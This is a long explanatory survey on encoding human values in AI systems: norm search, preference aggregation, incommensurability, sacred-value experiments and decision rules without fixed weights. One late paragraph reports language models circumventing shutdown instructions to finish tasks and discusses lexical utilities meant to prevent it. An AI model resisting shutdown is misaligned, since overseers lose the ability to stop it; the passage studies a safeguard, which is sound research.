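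The norms consist of twelve numbers: five tax rates, five shares of the fund, the probability of catching an evader (at most one half) and the size of the fine. A genetic algorithm starts with 100 random sets of norms, combines the better ones to produce new sets, and repeats. It scores each set by running a ten-step simulation 500 times. Unlike Sierra and colleagues, Montes and Sierra score only the final state, so hardship in earlier steps doesn't itself affect the score.

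They defined equality as 1 − 2G, where G is the Gini index, a standard measure of inequality that is 0 when everyone has the same wealth. Fairness is 1 if all ten evaders end up in the poorest group and −1 if none do. To serve both values, they tried maximising the product of the two scores (made negative if both scores are negative) and, separately, the lower of the two average scores.

| What the search maximised | Equality | Fairness |
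|---|---|---|
| Nothing (the initial state) | 0.34 | −0.59 |
| Equality | 0.95 | −0.28 |
| Fairness | 0.60 | 0.93 |
| The product | 0.71 | 0.88 |
| The lower score | 0.74 | 0.74 |

The best norms for fairness also make the society more equal, but the best norms for equality are bad for fairness. The product reached 0.66, which isn't comparable with 0.95 and 0.93 because multiplying two numbers below 1 always gives a smaller one.

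The norms chosen for fairness alone would have a higher plain average (0.77) than the balanced ones (0.74). Of the four sets of norms the searches found, the balanced set would have the highest weighted sum only if equality had nearly five times the weight of fairness. With slightly more weight on equality, the norms that let most evaders prosper would score highest.

The conflict between the values comes partly from how Montes and Sierra measure fairness. Under the norms for equality, everybody has nearly the same wealth, but most evaders are slightly richer than the others and so belong to the richest group. Each evader in that group counts equally against fairness, regardless of how much richer they are.

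The norms for fairness also work unexpectedly. They catch and fine evaders about as much as the norms for equality do, but they tax the two richest groups at 72 and 66 per cent, because undetected evaders collect there. Much of the money goes to the middle of the wealth distribution. The poorest group is taxed at 1 per cent and receives 2 per cent of the fund, so evaders who fall into it stay there, along with any honest agents. The norms for the product take 79 per cent of the second-poorest group's wealth at every step. A real population would resist or leave, but these agents cannot respond.

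Montes and Sierra measure each norm's contribution with the Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing credit among members of a team. It adds the norms one at a time, in every possible order, and averages how much each one raises the score. Of the total gain of 0.61 in equality, the tax rates account for 0.50 and the rules for sharing out the fund for only 0.03. But the baseline already gives each group a fifth of the fund, which is close to what the best norms give, so the sharing rules could add little.

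Riad, Carvalho and Golpayegani (2023) use a related evolutionary search to find norms that serve several values of different agents at once.

### Selecting norms from a ranking of values

Sometimes the candidate norms already exist, but nobody can say how much each one promotes a value. The method that Serramia, Lopez-Sanchez and Rodriguez-Aguilar (2020) present in *A Qualitative Approach to Composing Value-Aligned Norm Systems* needs only a ranking of the values and a list of which values each norm promotes. They criticise their earlier method, which turned the ranking into utilities and added them up, because it could favour a lower-ranked value if more norms supported it.

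In their example, a country chooses rules for an airport border. One norm lets everyone cross freely, which promotes free movement. Six others promote safety. Three of these require an identity card, a passport and a security check respectively, and the other three require a customs form from everybody, from foreigners or from locals. The chosen set cannot contain norms that conflict, such as free crossing and a security check, or norms that duplicate each other, such as requiring an identity card and requiring a passport.

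The method first ranks the norms by the values they promote, and then ranks all the sets of norms. A set with a norm from the top of the ranking ranks above any set without one, and among sets that are otherwise alike, the larger one ranks higher. If the country ranks free movement first, it lets everyone cross and adopts no other norm, because every other norm conflicts with free crossing. If it ranks safety first, it adopts as many compatible safety norms as it can, such as the identity card, the security check and the customs form.

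This avoids made-up numbers, but the method doesn't show whether a security check does more for safety than a customs form. Free crossing would also win no matter how many safety norms it excluded, just as an argument based on the top value wins no matter how trivial the benefit.

Montes and Sierra object that Serramia and colleagues assume the link between norms and values instead of testing the norms' consequences. *Encoding Ethics to Compute Value-Aligned Norms* also notes that researchers often use such links without defining them mathematically. A simulation tests consequences, but only those the designer has built into it.

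### Breaking a value into measurable properties

All these methods need a measurable meaning for each value, and groups can disagree about that meaning, as users of the uHelp app did about fairness. Osman and d'Inverno represent a value's meaning with a value taxonomy, a diagram that branches from an abstract value into more specific ones. Each branch can end in a property that a program can check. Under fairness, "balanced give and take" leads to two properties, one that a member's requests for help are in proportion to their offers, and another that the requests are in proportion to their accepted offers. "Balanced division of labour" leads to a third, that tasks are spread evenly among the volunteers.

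Two versions of give and take are useful because some people volunteer but are never chosen. If the app counted only accepted offers, it would stop them from asking for help. (As printed, the formulas divide requests by offers and require a result above 1, which would reward members who ask more than they give. The surrounding text makes clear that the reverse is intended.)

Each item in the taxonomy has an importance between −1 and 1, and a general value's importance is an average of the importances of the items below it. A community can keep the shared taxonomy and change the importances. The group supporting older people sets both give-and-take properties to 0 and the even division of labour to 0.9. The single mothers, who began with give and take, later adopt the even division of labour too, with importances of 0.8 for requests in proportion to offers and 0.7 for evenly spread tasks.

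Osman and d'Inverno score a community's behaviour by multiplying each property's importance by how well the behaviour satisfies it, adding the results and dividing by the number of properties. For example, if keeping requests in proportion to offers has an importance of 1 and is 50 per cent satisfied, and spreading tasks evenly has an importance of 0.5 and is 90 per cent satisfied, the score is (1 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.9) / 2 = 0.475.

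Because the score is divided by the number of properties, perfect behaviour would score only 0.75 here, and adding a third property of importance 0.1 would lower the community's score to 0.35 even if the community satisfied that property completely. Dividing by the total importance would be better, at least when no importance is negative. The community would then score 0.63, perfect behaviour would score 1, and adding a minor property that the community fully satisfied could no longer lower its score.

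### Whose weights count

The members of a community may also disagree about how important each value is, so the designer has to combine their views. The result can depend on whether the designer combines scores across values or across people first. Suppose a norm scores 1 for safety and 0 for privacy in Ana's view, and the reverse in Ben's. If the designer takes each person's lower score and then averages over people, the norm gets 0, but averaging over people first and then taking the lower score gives 0.5. Sierra and colleagues note that plain averages give the same result in either order.

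Lera-Leri, Bistaffa and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Pluralistic Value Alignment*, look for the group view that is closest to everyone's individual views. Person i's preference for value j over value k is a number Pᵢ(j, k) between 0 and 1, where 0.5 means indifference. If wᵢ is the person's influence, the group's preferences P are those that minimise:

U_p = (Σᵢ wᵢ Σ_{j,k} |Pᵢ(j, k) − P(j, k)|^p)^{1/p}

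The parameter p determines how much large disagreements count. At p = 1, a disagreement twice as large counts twice as much, and the result is the median, which Lera-Leri and colleagues call utilitarian and associate with the majority. At p = 2, the result is the weighted average. As p grows, the largest disagreement counts for more, and at p = ∞ only the largest counts. They call the result at p = ∞ egalitarian because it limits how far the worst-off person is from the group's view.

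Suppose three residents share a care robot, and their preferences for health over enjoyment are 0.2, 0.3 and 1.

| p | Group preference for health | Largest disagreement | Total disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.8 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| ∞ | 0.6 | 0.4 | 1.1 |

At p = 1 the robot puts enjoyment first, as two of the three residents want. At p = ∞ it puts health first to accommodate the third. Under this setting the resident at 0.2 has a reason to exaggerate, because claiming a preference of 0 would move the result from 0.6 to 0.5, while the same claim would change nothing at p = 1.

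Lera-Leri and colleagues illustrate the method with 34 countries in the European Values Study, a large survey. They compare religiosity with permissiveness, and represent a country's preference for religiosity by the share of its citizens who say religion is important in their lives. These shares range from 0.22 in Czechia to 0.94 in Georgia.

| p | Preference for religiosity, equal influence | Preference for religiosity, influence by population |
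|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.504 | 0.444 |
| Halfway between the two extremes | 0.543 | 0.512 |
| ∞ | 0.580 | 0.580 |

When countries are weighted by population, permissiveness ranks first at p = 1, because large countries such as Germany, France and Britain tend to favour it, but religiosity ranks first at p = ∞. The combined view of adoption by same-sex couples also changes. At p = 1 it is slightly favourable from the standpoint of religiosity (0.007) and more favourable from that of permissiveness (0.187). At p = ∞ it is negative from both standpoints (−0.158 and −0.077).

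At p = ∞, population makes no difference and only the two most extreme countries affect the result. The result of 0.58 is the midpoint between Czechia and Georgia, so the other 32 countries could move anywhere between those two without changing it. Protecting the outliers has little effect on the other countries here. With equal influence, moving from p = 1 to p = ∞ reduces the largest disagreement from 0.44 to 0.36 and raises the average disagreement only from 0.181 to 0.186.

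Lera-Leri and colleagues stress that the survey figures are only an illustration. Like other ratings of importance, they don't measure how much of one value anyone would give up for the other.

A designer doesn't have to choose a single p. *A General Approach for Computing a Consensus* (2024) combines several ethical principles and reweights them because earlier attempts were heavily biased towards p = 1. *Finding our common moral values* (2025) argues that the right way to combine value systems depends on the problem.

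Lera-Leri and colleagues also combine people's judgements of how far each action promotes a value, which can lose a concern that everyone shares. In their example, Western mourners show respect by wearing black, while some Asian cultures favour white. If half of a group scores black at 1 and white at −1, and the other half does the opposite, both colours average 0. In the combined value system, the colour of funeral clothes is then irrelevant to respect, although everyone in the group thinks it matters.

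With three or more values, the combined preferences can also go round in a circle. Suppose one resident ranks health above enjoyment above thrift, another ranks enjoyment above thrift above health, and a third ranks thrift above health above enjoyment. Each comparison has a two-to-one majority, so at p = 1 the group prefers health to enjoyment, enjoyment to thrift, and thrift to health. This is the difficulty behind Arrow's theorem. Averaging doesn't remove it, because at p = 2 all three preferences are two thirds. At p = ∞ they can all be 0.5, which ends the circle but leaves the robot with no ranking.

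## Whether values can be weighed on one scale at all

A group can fail to rank three options even if each member ranks them easily. One person can also fail to rank two options, and some philosophers think this happens because the values involved have no common scale. If they are right, correct weights do not exist, so no questionnaire or learning algorithm can find them.

### No common unit, or no ranking

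This objection to weighting often conflates two claims. One is that two values are incommensurable, meaning that no common unit measures both. The other is that two options are incomparable, meaning that no ranking of them would be correct, even as equals.

Values that share no common unit can still be ranked. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* gives the example from Greek geometry behind the word "incommensurable". No length fits a whole number of times into both the side and the diagonal of a square, yet the diagonal is longer. Similarly, a care robot that puts health strictly above desire can rank any two meals that differ in health, although no amount of desire makes up for a loss of health. Even without that priority, it can rank one meal above another that is less healthy and less enjoyable.

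The example of the square also offers some support for weighting. Mathematicians eventually put the side and diagonal on one scale by accepting irrational numbers, with the diagonal equal to √2 times the side. Failing to find a common unit in one system of measurement therefore doesn't prove that no common scale exists.

The second claim does imply the first. If a common unit measured everything that matters about two options, their totals would rank them. A single pair of options that nobody could rank would therefore be a serious problem for weighting. (Many philosophers use "incommensurable" for both ideas, and Andersson and Herlitz, in *Value Incommensurability* (2022), use it for every kind of hard comparison.)

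### The small-improvement argument

During the Second World War, a student of the philosopher Jean-Paul Sartre had to choose between staying in France with his mother, who badly needed him, and trying to reach England to join the Free French Forces. If he thought about it for weeks and found neither option better, the two might be exactly equally good.

To test this, suppose somebody offers him a slightly safer route to England. Leaving by the safer route is better than leaving by the original one. If staying and leaving were exactly equally good, this small improvement would tip the balance and he ought to go. But it is hard to believe that a slightly safer route would settle the matter. With A for leaving, A+ for leaving by the safer route and B for staying, the argument is:

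1. Neither A nor B is better than the other.
2. A+ is better than A.
3. A+ is not better than B.
4. So A and B are not equally good, since otherwise A+ would be better than B.

It follows from 1 and 4 that staying and leaving form a hard choice. Someone choosing between two identical cans of soup does not face a hard choice, because a one-cent discount on either one is enough reason to take it.

The pain of a choice doesn't show that its options are incomparable. In the novel *Sophie's Choice*, a guard at a concentration camp forces a mother to choose which of her two children will live. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that the two outcomes may be equally bad, because the same considerations count in favour of each child.

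The argument predates most of the philosophical debate about it. The mathematical psychologist Duncan Luce published a version of it about preferences in 1958 and credited it to Howard Raiffa, Keeney's co-author.

### Why no utility function fits

A utility function u represents somebody's preferences if, for any options X and Y:

the person prefers X to Y if and only if u(X) > u(Y)

Suppose the student's preferences match the argument. He prefers neither A nor B, he prefers A+ to A, and he does not prefer A+ to B. The proof that no utility function represents these preferences takes three steps:

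1. He prefers neither A nor B, so neither u(A) nor u(B) is the larger number. Therefore u(A) = u(B).
2. He prefers A+ to A, so u(A+) > u(A).
3. It follows that u(A+) > u(B), so he must prefer A+ to B. But he doesn't.

A weighted sum is one kind of utility function, so no weights represent his preferences either.

This failure is worse than the earlier ones, which could be fixed by changing the formula for u. Curving the extents let the balanced care plan win when no weights could select it, and a product term handled the interaction between health and company. Neither remedy helps the student, because any formula that gives each option a single number ranks all the options. The student's case violates completeness, the assumption that of any two options, one is better or they are equally good. Debreu's theorem about adding scores starts from that assumption.

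A designer could still choose numbers that respect every preference the student has, such as 10 for staying, 10 for leaving and 10.1 for leaving by the safer route. But these numbers also rank leaving by the safer route above staying, a preference he doesn't have, and a program acting on them would send him to England because of the route. Raising the score for staying to 11 would keep him at home, which he doesn't prefer either.

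The proof is about the student's preferences. *Incommensurability and Vagueness* makes the corresponding point about value itself: if neither of two items is better and they are not equally good, no numbers can represent how they rank. Whether two items can really be related this way depends on why the choice between them is hard.

### Four explanations of a hard choice

Philosophers have four main explanations, and these have different consequences for a designer who is looking for weights.

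| Explanation | How staying and leaving compare | Could a single utility function be correct? |
|---|---|---|
| Incomparability | They don't | No |
| Parity | By a fourth relation, besides better, worse and equally good | No |
| Vagueness | "Better" is too imprecise to give a definite answer | Only after an arbitrary decision about what "better" means |
| Ignorance | One is better or they are equally good, but nobody knows which | Yes, though nobody may be able to find it |

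**Incomparability.** The legal philosopher Joseph Raz accepted the small-improvement argument. He gave the example of a person who could succeed as either a lawyer or a clarinettist. Neither career is better and they are not equally good, so Raz concluded that no comparison between them is true. This explains why further research often doesn't help. The student could learn everything about the crossing and his mother's health and still be unable to rank his options. Raz didn't think this makes the choice irrational, since the student has good reasons for each option and may act on either set.

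The main objection to Raz's view is that very different options are often easy to compare. In *The Possibility of Parity* (2002), the philosopher Ruth Chang compares the creativity of Mozart and Michelangelo. Neither seems more creative, and a slight improvement in one wouldn't change that. But Mozart was clearly more creative than Talentlessi, an imaginary, very bad sculptor. Music and sculpture therefore can't be incomparable as such, and Raz has to explain why Mozart can be compared with Talentlessi but not with Michelangelo.

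**Parity.** Chang argues that Mozart and Michelangelo are comparable after all by picturing a long line of sculptors from Michelangelo down to Talentlessi, each slightly worse than the one before in a single respect. Mozart is comparable with Talentlessi, and Chang holds that such a small difference can't turn a comparable pair into an incomparable one. Mozart is therefore also comparable with the next sculptor up the line, and so on up to Michelangelo. Since neither artist is more creative and they aren't equally creative, a fourth relation must hold between them, which Chang calls being "on a par".

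Wlodek Rabinowicz has given this relation a clearer meaning. On his account, one option is better than another if people are rationally required to prefer it, and two options are on a par if people may rationally prefer either. Two people could then choose differently between law and music without either being mistaken, much as Searle expected of people who rank values differently.

Chang's argument is troublingly similar to an ancient paradox. If one hair never makes the difference between being bald and not being bald, then a man with a full head of hair must be bald, because removing his hairs one at a time would eventually leave him bald. Elson (2014), in *Heaps and Chains*, argues that Chang's argument exploits the vagueness of "is comparable with" in the same way. Chang anticipated this objection and denied that the phrase is vague, but Elson finds the defence unsuccessful. The objection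 counts against the argument more than against parity itself, which could exist even if the line of sculptors doesn't prove it.

**Vagueness.** John Broome thinks that hard choices are like borderline cases of baldness. In a chapter of Andersson and Herlitz's book, he varies the option of leaving while holding the option of staying constant. Leaving is definitely better if the student can easily reach England and will be very useful there, and staying is definitely better if he will almost certainly die on the way. Somewhere in between, "better" is too vague to settle which option is better. Each way of making the word precise puts the boundary at a different point, and a statement is definitely true only if it is true under every such way.

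This explanation needs no new relation, because everyone already accepts that words are vague. It also explains why the case for leaving seems to grow gradually as the route becomes safer, since leaving by a safer route is better than staying under more of the precise meanings.

Broome's best evidence is a puzzle about two choices. On the first day, the student can leave by a fairly safe route, but he stays. The next day only a more dangerous route is open, and he takes it, so he ends up with a worse option than the one he turned down. If staying and leaving are incomparable or on a par, each choice seems permissible on its own, and it is hard to say what he did wrong.

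Vagueness can explain the mistake. On each precise meaning of "better", the safe route is either better than staying or not. If it is, he should have left on the first day. If it isn't, staying is at least as good as the safe route, which is better than the dangerous route, so he should have stayed on the second day. So he definitely made a mistake, even if nothing determines which choice was the mistake. But not everybody will agree that he made one, and Broome himself once held that the student may do nothing wrong.

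Chang, in another chapter of the book, objects that people can settle a vague question by decree but can't settle a hard choice that way. If it is vague whether the actor Jason Statham is bald, anyone can settle the question by stipulating a definition of "bald". If the student stipulates that leaving is better, he still has to ask whether it is. Some defenders of vagueness attribute this to anxiety about high stakes. Chang replies that a teacher who has to decide which of two very different finger paintings is more beautiful has little at stake, but still can't find the answer by stipulating one.

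Broome has also had to give up the collapsing principle, which he had used to argue that vagueness leaves no room for incomparability. The principle says that if X is definitely not better than Y, but Y is not definitely not better than X, then Y is definitely better than X. Luke Elson found a counterexample. He prefers large countries for holidays and doesn't care about size otherwise. China is definitely large, Ireland definitely isn't, and France is borderline. Ireland is definitely not better than France, but France might be better than Ireland, so the principle implies that France is definitely better, which requires France to be definitely large. But the same reasoning about France and China implies that France is definitely not large. Elson still favours the vagueness explanation, and *Incommensurability as vagueness* defends it without the principle.

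**Ignorance.** According to the philosopher Donald Regan, for any two well-specified things, either one is better or they are exactly equal in value, and choices are hard because people can't tell which. This explanation is the most convenient for a designer, who can treat the weights as unknown quantities and estimate them.

The best recent case for a complete ranking is based on how comparative words work. In *The case for comparability*, Dorr, Nebel and Zuehl (2023) observe that comparisons follow the same logic no matter what is being compared. If John is "glofer" than Mary and Mary is glofer than Fred, then John is glofer than Fred, whatever "glofer" means. Dorr and colleagues argue that this logic includes comparability, so if two things can each be more or less good, either one is better or they are equally good, just as any two people are the same height or one is taller.

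One of Dorr and colleagues' arguments uses the principle that anything good is better than anything that isn't. On this principle, a good career is always comparable with one that isn't good. Risberg and Carlsson reject the arguments from this principle in *In defense of value incomparability* (2024). Even if Dorr and colleagues are right, they haven't shown that hard choices result from ignorance, because Broome could agree that one option must be better than, worse than or exactly as good as the other, and add that it is indefinite which of these holds.

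Ignorance is least convincing as an explanation when there is nothing left to find out. Chang imagines someone tasting a sharp cup of coffee and a fragrant cup of jasmine tea. Neither tastes better to her, and a slightly more fragrant tea would taste better to her than the first tea but not better than the coffee. She is the authority on what tastes better to her, so it is odd to insist that one of them does and she can't tell. The philosopher Jeff McMahan objected that the taste of the coffee may have faded from memory by the time she drinks the tea, and said he had had this trouble with whiskeys. Chang responded by changing the example to two dresses hanging side by side.

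Different hard choices may have different explanations. Sartre's student doesn't know whether he will reach England, while the person choosing between coffee and tea has all the relevant facts. From outside, the two cases look the same, because neither person can choose and slightly improving one option doesn't settle the matter. More data would help only if the problem is ignorance.

### The case for weighing

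People often trade very different values against each other. Parents accept better-paid jobs that leave them fewer evenings with their children, and governments limit spending on road safety even though more would save lives. Suppose a government pays $2 million for a crash barrier that will save one life, but refuses to pay $5 million for another that would also save one. Even if no minister would say so, the government is acting as if a life were worth at least $2 million and at most $5 million.

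Refusing to think about such rates can lead to avoidable deaths. If the same government turns down two barriers elsewhere that would each save a life for $1 million, it could have saved two people with the money it spent to save one. This is a strong argument for consistency, but it doesn't require a common scale for lives and money, because anyone who counts lives can see the waste, whatever they think a life is worth.

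Clear cases are better evidence for a common scale. In a note to *The Possibility of Parity*, Chang observes that even when two kinds of things seem impossible to compare, people can usually rank a superb example of one against a pitiful example of the other. If the student's mother needed him only to carry the shopping, and he had skills that would save thousands of soldiers, he should go. So filial duty and patriotism can be weighed against each other in some cases, and a defender of weighting will say that the difficult cases lie between the clear ones on the same scale.

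But clear cases at both ends can exist alongside a gap in the middle, as in Broome's range of routes to England, and they don't establish a fixed rate. The philosopher David Wiggins suggested that two values are incommensurable if there is no general way in which they trade off across all situations. Each conflict might still have a right answer. It could be right to put health first at an ordinary dinner and enjoyment first at a birthday party, even if no exchange rate covers both meals. Henry Richardson distinguishes strong commensurability, where there is a single common measure, from weak commensurability, where each conflict has some basis for ranking the options. A designer who wants one set of weights for all situations needs strong commensurability.

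People's choices may not reveal a rate, although some economists would say that the rate is whatever those choices reveal, since an observer can always look for weights that would produce them. Sartre's student has to do something even if he ranks neither option higher, so his staying at home doesn't show that he thinks it better. If he would stay on some days and leave on others, with nothing else changed, a single utility function can allow both choices only by scoring the options equally. The slightly safer route should then always persuade him to go. If he would still sometimes stay, his choices reveal no rate.

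### Values that people refuse to price

Value pluralists believe there are several basic values, none of which is a form of another. Andersson and Herlitz trace the modern use of "incommensurability" in ethics to Isaiah Berlin's 1958 lecture "Two Concepts of Liberty", where he suggested that different kinds of liberty may clash as absolute and incommensurable values. Berlin insisted that people who give up liberty for equality or justice have still lost liberty. They may be right to give it up, but the equality or justice they gain is not more liberty.

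This is a good objection to describing every sacrifice as a net gain on a common scale, but it doesn't show that the options can't be ranked. The philosopher James Griffin pointed out that a loss can be irreplaceable even when the choice is easy. Someone who clearly prefers two scoops of vanilla ice cream to one of chocolate still goes without chocolate. A model with separate extents for each value can record this loss.

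An agent can have several values without facing hard choices. The care robot, for example, has two values and may still rank every meal on the menu. Hard choices can also arise with only one value because, as Chang notes with reference to John Stuart Mill's distinction between the quality and quantity of pleasures, even a single value might have aspects that are difficult to compare.

A more radical reply is that some goods are available only to people who refuse to price them. Raz imagined someone being offered a large sum of money to leave their spouse for a month. Most people would be insulted. If companionship were merely worth more than the sum, the sensible response would be to decline politely or ask for more. Raz thought that believing companionship and money to be incommensurable is part of what makes someone capable of companionship. The same applies to friendship, because someone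 who has worked out what a friend's company is worth per hour is no longer treating them as a friend.

Raz thinks that people who take the money aren't acting against reason, but have chosen a way of life that excludes this kind of relationship. He did not conclude that companionship outranks money. Chang objects that the incommensurability then depends on a social convention such as marriage, and on whether a person takes part in it. Refusing an explicit price is also different from having no rate at all. Many people who would be insulted by the offer accept jobs that take them away from home for a month, and would turn the same jobs down if the pay were low enough.

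Elizabeth Anderson argues that some comparisons have no practical point, and that without one there is no truth about how the things compare. Ranking all works of art by their value would be foolish. If saving a dying mother meant giving up a friendship, a decent person would ask what they owed to the mother and the friend, and wouldn't estimate the total value of each. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Chang replies that people sometimes need the comparisons Anderson considers pointless. A museum with money for one painting, for example, has to compare paintings. But Anderson's example of the mother and the friend is still a warning to designers, because a model that stores both as amounts on one scale leaves out the obligations people actually think about.

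### Experiments on sacred values

Psychologists call a value sacred if people treat it as ruling out comparisons and trade-offs. It doesn't have to be religious, and *Omission and Compromise* mentions flags and national holidays as examples. In early laboratory experiments, mostly with North American students, participants reacted angrily to the idea of exchanging a sacred value for money, but it was fairly easy to get them to compromise. Some researchers concluded that such values are only "pseudosacred", and that people give them up if offered enough.

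In *Sacred bounds on rational resolution of violent political conflict*, Ginges, Atran and colleagues (2007) tested this with people who had much more at stake. They surveyed 601 Jewish settlers in the West Bank and Gaza, 535 Palestinian refugees and 719 Palestinian students, about half of whom identified with Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad. All of them opposed the compromises in question. Some also said they would reject any such trade, however great the benefit to their people. This group, whom the researchers called moral absolutists, made up 46 per cent of the settlers and 54 per cent of the students.

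Each participant read one of three versions of a hypothetical peace deal, chosen at random. The first contained only the compromise. The second added an incentive, usually money. The third added a symbolic concession by the other side. Each group had two sets of deals, and these are examples:

| Group | Compromise | Added incentive | Added concession |
|---|---|---|---|
| Settlers | Israel gives up 99% of the West Bank | The US pays Israel $1 billion a year for 100 years | Palestinians give up their claim to a right of return |
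| Refugees | Palestinians give up the right of return | The US and the EU pay Palestine $1 billion a year for 100 years | Israel gives up what it believes is its sacred right to the West Bank |
| Students | Palestinians give up sovereignty over East Jerusalem | Israel pays each Palestinian family $1,000 a year for 10 years | Israel gives up what it believes is its sacred right to the West Bank |

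The incentives reduced anger and support for violent opposition among participants who were not absolutists, as an economist would expect, but increased both among the absolutists.

The symbolic concessions made the absolutists less hostile, although they brought no material benefit and didn't make people more confident that the deal would work. The odds of intense anger and disgust among the students fell by about half, as did the odds that a refugee reported joy at hearing of a suicide attack. The odds that a settler strongly supported a violent response fell by three quarters. So the absolutists did not treat their sacred values as infinitely important. They were more willing to accept a loss if the other side suffered a similar one.

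These reactions don't fit a simple model whose only values are land and money, because the money made the deal worse. If money has a positive weight, adding $1 billion a year always raises the weighted sum. Under a strict ranking with land first, the money should make no difference to a deal that gives up the land. A designer could add dignity as a third value, which the offer of payment demotes. The offer itself matters here, as well as what people would receive, just as the traveller on the railway platform enjoyed reading the novel whatever state it led to.

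A weighted sum could fit the results again if it included dignity, so the experiment doesn't prove that no exchange rate exists. It measured anger and attitudes to violence, and nobody had to accept or reject a real deal.

*The price of your soul* used real payments. Participants could name a price between $1 and $100 for signing a statement that went against one of their stated values, or they could opt out. Most people did not sell all their values. The most common responses were to ask for $1 or to opt out, and requests became rarer as prices approached $100. The experimenters inferred that a higher limit would have made little difference. That is a long extrapolation from $100, and signing didn't oblige anybody to act on the statement. Still, it looks as if people will sign away some values for very little and refuse to sell others. If everyone simply had a price, and some prices were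 above the limit, one would expect more requests just below $100.

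## Ways to decide without a single set of weights

An agent does not need exchange rates between its values if each value has a minimum that every acceptable outcome must meet. Wyner and colleagues use this idea in their planner, which compares each score only with the minimum for the same value.

### Minimum standards

The planner accepts only facts that meet all the agent's minimums, the same test that Wallner and colleagues apply to premises. In the worked example, the agent has two values, Q and P, which could stand for privacy and law enforcement. Its minimum is 1 for Q and 2 for P.

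| Fact | Score on Q (minimum 1) | Score on P (minimum 2) | Acceptable |
|---|---|---|---|
| p1 | 2 | 1 | No |
| p2 | 2 | 2 | Yes |
| p3 | 3 | 2 | Yes |
| p4 | 1 | 3 | Yes |

At the start, p1 and p2 are true, and the agent wants to make p4 true. Two plans begin with an action that makes p3 true and finish with an action that makes p4 true. The first action makes p1 false in one plan and leaves it true in the other. The planner permits both plans because it checks only the facts that an action introduces. It would reject a final action that introduced p1 along with p4.

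Wyner and colleagues also offer a stricter rule, under which an action that depends on an unacceptable fact must remove that fact. The second plan satisfies this rule too, since none of its actions depends on p1. An agent could therefore obey both rules and still leave every unacceptable fact in place.

Setting minimums takes very little information, because a designer can measure each value on any scale, as long as the scores are in the right order and the minimum is on the same scale. But a high score on one value never makes up for a low score on another. The planner also treats p2 and p3 alike, although p3 scores higher on Q and just as high on P. Wyner and colleagues leave the choice between acceptable actions to future work. They connect the planner with satisficing consequentialism, the view that an act is permissible if its consequences are good enough. Many critics find the alternative,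 that people must always do the best they can, too demanding.

The planner checks each fact separately, so small harms can accumulate. A plan with twenty slight intrusions on privacy is acceptable if each one meets the minimum, but a single intrusion just below the minimum rules a plan out.

High minimums can also rule out every option. If the agent raised both of its minimums by 1, none of the four facts would meet both. Somebody would then have to decide which minimum to lower and by how much, which is the kind of trade-off the minimums were supposed to avoid.

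### Strict priority and very large weights

Lexical priority, where the most important value decides unless the options tie on it, always gives the agent an answer. If the menu is finite, a large enough weight on that value produces the same ranking, as in the Public Civility Game. Suppose that any two meals that differ in health differ by at least 1 point, and that no two meals differ by more than 20 points in desire. If health has more than 20 times the weight of desire, the weighted sum ranks the meals exactly as strict priority for health would. But no ratio is large enough for every possible menu. If the shop adds a soup that is only half a point healthier than the salad, the robot may need a ratio above 40.

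Debreu showed in 1954 that no utility function can represent strict priority when the scores vary continuously. For example, if health can take any value from 0 to 1, and each level of health is available as a dull meal or a tasty one, no utility function can rank all these meals by health first and taste second.

1. At each level of health, the tasty meal is better than the dull one, so it has a higher utility. Between any two different numbers there is always a fraction (a ratio of whole numbers), so one can pick a fraction between the two utilities.
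2. A dull meal at a higher level of health is better than a tasty meal at a lower level. The two utilities at the higher level are therefore both above the two at the lower level, and different levels of health get different fractions.
3. Every number from 0 to 1 would then have a fraction of its own. This is impossible, because Georg Cantor proved that there are more numbers between 0 and 1 than there are fractions.

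The failure comes from the sudden jump from one level of health to the next, which Debreu also had to exclude in his theorem about adding scores. Hard choices don't cause it, because strict priority ranks every pair of meals.

Computers store only finitely many numbers, so in principle a programmer can always find a large enough weight, but very large weights cause rounding errors. Standard 64-bit arithmetic keeps about 16 significant digits, so if a point of health counts for 10¹⁷ points of desire, the computer loses a one-point difference in desire. It is safer to store the scores as a list and compare them in order.

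In *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) recommend such lists for a robot that has to obey an instruction to shut down. They cite experiments in which language models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, sometimes circumvented a shutdown instruction to finish a task. With ordinary utilities, enough progress on the task can outweigh any finite penalty for disobeying. They therefore give up the Archimedean property, which guarantees that enough small gains exceed any large one, and rank obeying the instruction strictly above the task. The robot's preference also has to depend on what the person says, because a robot that always preferred to be on would resist shutdown and one that always preferred to be off would try to cause it.

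Strict priority works badly with small probabilities. If the robot first compares actions by the probability that it will obey, and considers the task only to break ties, it will abandon a day's work to reduce the risk of a failed shutdown from one in a billion to one in two billion. Exact ties between probabilities are rare, so the task might hardly ever influence its decisions. The designer could tell the robot to ignore differences below a certain size, but would then have to decide how much of the task a difference of that size is worth.

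### Sets of weights

A designer who doubts there is one correct exchange rate can still rule out absurd ones. Few drivers, for example, would burn a tank of fuel to save a second. The designer can allow a range of weights and rank one option above another only if it scores higher under every weighting in that range.

In the example from Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues, a driver chooses between a short route through the city and a longer one that saves fuel. Let w be the weight of efficiency and 1 − w the weight of sustainability. The totals are:

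route 1: −1.8w − 2.0(1 − w) = 0.2w − 2.0

route 2: −2.1w − 1.2(1 − w) = −0.9w − 1.2

The two totals are equal when w is about 0.727. Route 1 has the higher total when w is larger, and route 2 does when w is smaller.

Suppose the driver considers any w from 0.6 to 0.8 reasonable. One option is better than another if its total is at least as high for every w in this range and higher for at least one. Two options are equally good if their totals are the same for every w in the range. Route 2 has the higher total at 0.6 and route 1 has the higher total at 0.8, so the driver faces a hard choice in which neither route is better and the two are not equally good.

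Suppose that route 2's sustainability rises slightly, from −1.2 to −1.1. The new version is better than the old one for every permissible w, but it still isn't better than route 1, because the crossover has only moved to 0.75, which is inside the range. This is the pattern in the small-improvement argument, and no single utility function can reproduce it. Larger changes do rank the two routes. Route 2 becomes better if its sustainability rises to −0.8, and route 1 becomes better if route 2's sustainability falls to −1.55.

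The calculation is quick because each total changes linearly with w. If a route is better at both ends of the range, it is better everywhere in between. With more values, the designer has to check the corners of the set of allowed weights.

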